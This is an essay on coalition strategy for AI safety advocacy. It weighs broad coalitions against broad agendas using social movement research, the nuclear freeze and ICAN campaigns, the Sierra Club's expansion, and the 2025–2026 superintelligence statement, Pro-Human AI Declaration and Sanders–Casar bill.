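AI safety groups could join the data center campaigns in a coalition whose only demand is a pause on construction, or they could adopt an agenda that also covers water, wages and clean power. People call both approaches "broad", but the word refers to the range of members in a coalition and to the number of demands in an agenda.

Choosing between a broad coalition and a broad agenda affects how many people can join. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of voters want mandatory testing of AI models, 50% want stronger unions and 50% want faster cuts in emissions. A coalition for testing can recruit from all of the 60%. An organization that asks its supporters to back all three demands can recruit only from those who agree with all of them. If views on the three were unrelated, that would be 15% of voters (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the same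 people tended to hold all three views, it could be as high as 50%, but most of those voters would probably support the same party.

The calculation overstates the loss, because few people check every position before they join a group. It also gives every supporter equal weight, though the 15% who agree with everything may do far more of the work.

### Activists who bring other causes with them

In a 2014 article, the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas compared ordinary antiwar groups with "hybrid" groups that had wider agendas, such as Code Pink, which combined feminism with opposition to war. They surveyed demonstrators in the American antiwar movement after September 11, 2001, and found that people who had been active in other movements were more likely to join the hybrids. The hybrids also brought more people to demonstrations. Earlier research had suggested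 that organizations with mixed identities lose legitimacy, but Heaney and Rojas found no such penalty.

The researchers interviewed people at protests, so they could not count those who stayed home because they disliked feminism or some other part of a group's program. Their result is good evidence about protest turnout, but much weaker evidence about persuading a skeptical senator, who would not have joined a protest anyway.

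Their other work suggests a drawback. Using 5,398 surveys from antiwar protests between 2007 and 2009, Heaney and Rojas found that the movement shrank as Democrats left it after their party's election victories, although American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many had apparently been protesting against a Republican president as much as against the wars. Barack Obama had also promised to leave Iraq, and a financial crisis had begun, so some may have left for reasons other than party loyalty. An AI campaign that recruits people through their dislike of Donald Trump could likewise lose them when he leaves office.

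Wider agendas can also split a movement. Jennifer Hadden mapped which climate groups worked together before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and interviewed activists. Most of the established groups belonged to the Climate Action Network, which lobbied negotiators over emissions. In 2007, campaigners against free trade and corporate power helped found a rival network, Climate Justice Now!. They brought new members and a tradition of street protest, but rejected carbon markets, which some lobbyists supported. Hadden found that groups tended to copy the tactics of those they worked with, so the movement reached Copenhagen with one wing lobbying in the conference hall and the other planning to disrupt the summit.

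In the summit's last days, the organizers shut out most observers, including lobbyists who had nothing to do with the protests. They did this partly because of the protests, but also because far more people had registered than the building could hold. The split had even less to do with the summit's failure to produce a binding treaty, since the United States, China and other large emitters disagreed about who should cut emissions.

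Established organizations are wary of new causes partly because of what their partners might think. Charli Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with people who worked on human rights, disarmament and humanitarian aid, and asked how leading organizations choose issues. Participants mentioned the proposer's reputation and the political climate, but when they discussed particular proposals, they talked mostly about the issue itself and about relations among organizations, such as whether a cause would fit with or disrupt other groups' existing work. The participants' explanations may differ from how organizations actually choose.

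Autonomous weapons were one of Carpenter's cases. A few academics founded a committee to limit them in 2009, but the large disarmament groups paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in late 2012. An international campaign began within months. Drones were also in the news by then, so Human Rights Watch may have sped up a campaign that was already coming. Still, if Carpenter is right, AI safety groups could gain more from persuading one well-connected union or humanitarian organization than from collecting dozens of small endorsements.

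### The nuclear freeze

The American nuclear freeze campaign built a coalition around a single demand, and it was far larger than any AI safety coalition has been. In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and verify that the other had stopped, so people could support the freeze without trusting the Soviet Union or wanting their own country to disarm first. That November, voters in western Massachusetts approved the idea, even in many towns that chose Ronald Reagan for president.

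About a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York on June 12, 1982. Organizers had quarreled over whether the march should also oppose racism and American military intervention abroad. That fall, nuclear freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on one. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 the following May, after Democrats had gained seats. The Senate set the proposal aside in October 1983.

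The demand for a nuclear freeze attracted so many people partly because they could interpret it in different ways. Three weeks after the House endorsed a freeze, it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, and some members voted for both. The House resolution would not have bound the president, so members could support it without giving up a weapon.

No nuclear freeze became law. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan, though the strong economy probably hurt him more than his nuclear policy did. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group. That year, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

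The historian Lawrence Wittner gives antinuclear protest much of the credit for bringing Reagan to negotiate. Others give more to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Reagan had offered to give up nuclear missiles in Europe in November 1981, after huge protests in European cities but before the freeze campaign reached its peak. The campaign clearly changed votes in the House and at the ballot box, but how much it contributed to the treaty is uncertain. Once arms talks made the danger seem less urgent, the campaign had little else to offer its members. An organization with several causes can keep its supporters busy when one fades.

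### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons kept to one demand but changed the argument for it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which grew out of the physicians' group IPPNW, began in 2007. Together with the Red Cross and sympathetic governments, it moved the discussion from military strategy to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Hospitals would be unable to treat burn victims, smoke could ruin harvests on other continents, and survivors would flee across borders. This gave doctors, aid workers and farmers' advocates their own reasons to support a ban, without requiring anyone to endorse a health or climate program.

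Attendance at three government conferences on these effects grew from 127 countries in Oslo in 2013 to 158 in Vienna in late 2014. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of it.

The humanitarian argument may deserve less credit for the treaty than the growing attendance suggests. Most of the countries that voted for the treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons in other agreements, so they gave up little by supporting it. Many were also frustrated that the nuclear powers had disarmed so slowly. They negotiated under rules that let a majority adopt a text, so the nuclear powers could not block it by staying away. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier bans did for landmines,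 but that could take decades.

A ban on superintelligence that followed this path might attract a hundred governments and none of those that host the leading AI companies.

### The Sierra Club's wider agenda

The Sierra Club, founded in 1892 to protect American wilderness, is the best-known recent example of an organization that took up more causes. Deseret News (2025) reports that Michael Brune, then the club's executive director, argued in 2017 against staying inside a "big, green box labeled 'environmental issues'". The club now also works on racial and economic injustice, voting rights, access to reproductive health care and criminal justice reform. A member who loves national parks but opposes abortion now has a reason to leave that she would not have had in 1990.

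In November 2025 The New York Times reported that the Sierra Club had torn itself apart after embracing social justice. The newspaper found that the club had lost 60% of the 4 million members and supporters it counted in 2019, which would leave about 1.6 million, and had laid off staff to close a budget gap. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, put the number at 3.38 million, including active email lists, which would be a fall of about 15%. She also wrote that the club had changed how it counts members, so neither percentage is reliable.

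The fundraising figures are no clearer. Blackford said 2019 was a record year because the club booked several years' worth of gifts from a capital campaign at once, which makes later years look worse. She also said the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. But consumer prices rose about 28% over that period, so fundraising grew after inflation only if the club raised less than about $70 million in 2017.

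Brune called for a wider agenda two years before the 2019 peak, so the timing doesn't fit a simple story of members leaving over new causes. Trump's first term may have hidden any losses. Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, argues that donors and volunteers rush to environmental groups when a hostile president first wins, as they did under Reagan, and that a second victory shocks them less. He blames the pandemic for more than half of the damage to trust and fellowship inside the club, which depends on volunteers who used to meet in person. He also thinks the Times confused disputes about pay and workplace complaints with a change in what the club campaigned for.

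Blackford runs the club and Karpf sits on its board, so both have reasons to defend it. But their explanations are plausible, and the Times could not rule them out by describing one organization. A better test would be to compare the club with environmental groups that relied as much on volunteers but kept a narrow agenda, and to ask former members why they left.

Karpf points out that people have accused the club of losing focus before. In the 1960s, when it took up pesticides and toxic waste, board member Alexander Hildebrand dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book had started the pesticide debate, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Membership still grew more than tenfold between 1952 and 1969. But pesticides kill birds in the places the club protected, so a hiker could see the connection at once. The connection with criminal justice takes more explaining, and a hiker can reject it without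 caring any less about forests.

### One sentence about superintelligence

AI safety's closest equivalent to the freeze is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 22, 2025. In 30 words, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Its preamble gives many reasons to sign, including economic obsolescence, lost liberties, national security risks and extinction.

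O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that the signers included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and sells advertisements, which has little to do with extinction. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day.

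The companies that would have to obey the ban did not join. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers but had not expected them to sign. He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the government stepped in, much as ICAN hopes to stigmatize nuclear weapons.

Like the freeze, the statement can mean different things to different people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Other signers may want a ban that lasts for decades. The text doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how to measure public support, or which systems count as superintelligence.

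### Thirty-three principles

Three months later, the institute brought a wide range of groups to New Orleans to draft a longer document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains 33 principles under five headings. One repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, and protection for children from emotional manipulation. The principles would also ban AI monopolies, deny AI legal personhood, and make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm.

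This agenda covers many issues, but all of them concern AI. The drafters left out climate change, energy, abortion, immigration and competition with China. The only mention of another global threat is a principle that AI systems must not be designed so that they can control weapons of mass destruction. Signers agree only with the "spirit" of the 33 principles, which makes it easier to endorse them all at once but harder to hold anyone to a particular one.

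The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 42 organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, and AI safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. None develops frontier AI models, and none is a major environmental or disarmament organization. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that Bannon and Beck also signed, and that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would help China.

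Supporters have promoted the same principles in very different language. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page from a progressive campaign group, attacks billionaires who want to get even richer. Each appeal gives its audience a familiar reason to sign. But a conservative who first saw the declaration on Ekō's page might see it as a left-wing cause, as some Republicans saw the Green New Deal.

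Coalition partners can also expect something in return. In a 2026 letter, 40 organizations led by labor groups and the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Unions had earlier backed a declaration that included a ban on superintelligence. The two endorsements may not have been an exchange, since the declaration already called for sharing AI's benefits broadly.

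### From a shared stage to a bill

The Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute held in Washington on September 15, 2026, showed both the coalition's agreement and its limits. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon both demanded tougher rules for AI and attacked the power of technology companies. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home.

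Their disagreement matters because fear of China is a leading argument against a pause. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that China would get ahead if Congress imposed a moratorium. A coalition that agrees on a domestic ban but not on what to do about China can't give him a joint answer.

Eight days later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill went well beyond what the coalition had agreed on.

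| Text | On superintelligence | Other demands | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | None | Public figures from left and right |
| Declaration, March 2026 | Same conditional ban | 32 other principles on AI | Unions, Christian groups, progressives, conservatives, AI safety groups |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Permanent ban | A pause on the most advanced AI, a new federal department, approval before deployment | Two progressive sponsors; some AI company employees |

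Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a partner from the declaration, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A conservative who signed the October statement could likewise object to a new department or a permanent ban without contradicting herself.

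The bill is the clearest policy result connected to the two texts, but the connection is loose. Sanders had already proposed in March to halt data center construction. The Hugging Face incident and warnings from AI company staff had also alarmed Congress over the summer, so he might have written a similar bill without either text. By December 2026, no federal law contained the ban.

The coalition may have achieved more by making AI safety look less partisan. Politicians can now point to Bannon when someone calls regulation a left-wing idea. Polls can't isolate that effect, because most Republicans already wanted more regulation and no pollster has compared voters who knew about the coalition with voters who didn't. The institute can spread the message through channels such as an $8 million advertising campaign in five states, which AFP reported in March. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also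 helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a standing body of more than 50 organizations that works on policy, technical standards and cooperation among countries other than the United States and China.

### Can AI safety afford a second cause?

The essay that compared AI safety advocates to a distracted astronomer seems compatible with much of this coalition. It argues that AI safety is political, since its supporters want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies and sign treaties with rivals. It objects to what it calls "hobby politics", such as opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. The case against them depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

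The essay assumes that people judge a warning by how single-minded the speaker seems. This may be true of some listeners, but the essay cites no evidence for it. Doctors who warned about COVID-19 also had opinions on schools and taxes, and many people believed them anyway.

The essay's claim that unrelated positions drive people away has better support. The Zika experiment found a similar effect when a story tied the virus to climate change, as did Marshall and colleagues when they attached social justice measures to climate policies. The essay's author also argues in the comments that such positions bring no real benefit to the main cause. Heaney and Rojas's hybrid groups are evidence against that, because their other causes helped them recruit. Whether a broad agenda would help AI safety therefore depends partly on whether it needs volunteers or Republican votes more. At the moment a bill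 needs the votes more, since Trump can veto legislation until January 2029 and most Senate bills need 60 votes.

The essay also treats credibility as something the whole movement shares, so that one researcher's posts about campus politics damage everyone's. If so, advice to individuals will achieve little, because a few people who ignore it can still damage the movement's credibility. A coalition with prominent members on both sides has some protection. Sanders and Bannon hold dozens of controversial opinions but mostly disagree with each other, so a voter can't infer from their joint appearance which party the issue belongs to. The essay recommends finding champions in both parties and giving each side its own reason to care.

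Its main historical evidence is climate change. It concedes that fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars portraying climate action as left-wing, and that the proposed solutions suited the left anyway. But it argues that activists made climate action easier to portray this way by taking up one fashionable cause after another, which convinced skeptical Republicans that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

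Karpf, by contrast, writes that environmentalism became more openly progressive from about 2005 because Republican leaders had already turned against it and movement organizations saw no way back to the bipartisanship of the 1970s. He doubts that climate groups would be much better off now if they had worked only on climate during Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency. His account is hard to accept for the whole period, because Heninger finds environmentalists allying with Democrats as early as the 1980s. But Karpf is persuasive about the recent past, since the Sierra Club's expansion in 2017 can't have caused a partisan split that was already decades old.

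That weakens the climate comparison as evidence that undisciplined activists cause polarization, but taking up a second cause could still be risky for AI safety. By 2017 the Sierra Club had few Republican supporters left to lose, while AI safety still has many, so the same choice could drive away more supporters.

The commenter who thinks that keeping away from the left has been damaging also believes that AI is most likely to cause extinction by first giving a few people dictatorial power. For someone with that view, fighting monopolies is part of preventing extinction, so the essay's rule of "no second cause" allows it. The declaration also has a separate heading for "Avoiding Concentration of Power". Someone who mainly fears that an AI system will escape its developers could apply the same rule and leave monopolies alone. The rule is useful for excluding housing policy, but it can't settle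 disagreements about what the first cause includes.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, argues that disasters such as floods and heatwaves never produced enough action on their own, and that this began to change when the movement grew beyond scientists to include school strikers, divestment campaigners and a group of elderly Swiss women who went to court. It warns that the Hugging Face incident could also fail to produce enough action, because AI safety lacks a broader movement to keep up the pressure.

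Those newcomers widened the climate movement's membership without necessarily adding to its demands. The Swiss women argued that heatwaves endangered them in particular, and asked their government to cut emissions faster. Teachers and parents could likewise explain how AI affects their pupils and children, and ask for the testing rules that safety groups already want.
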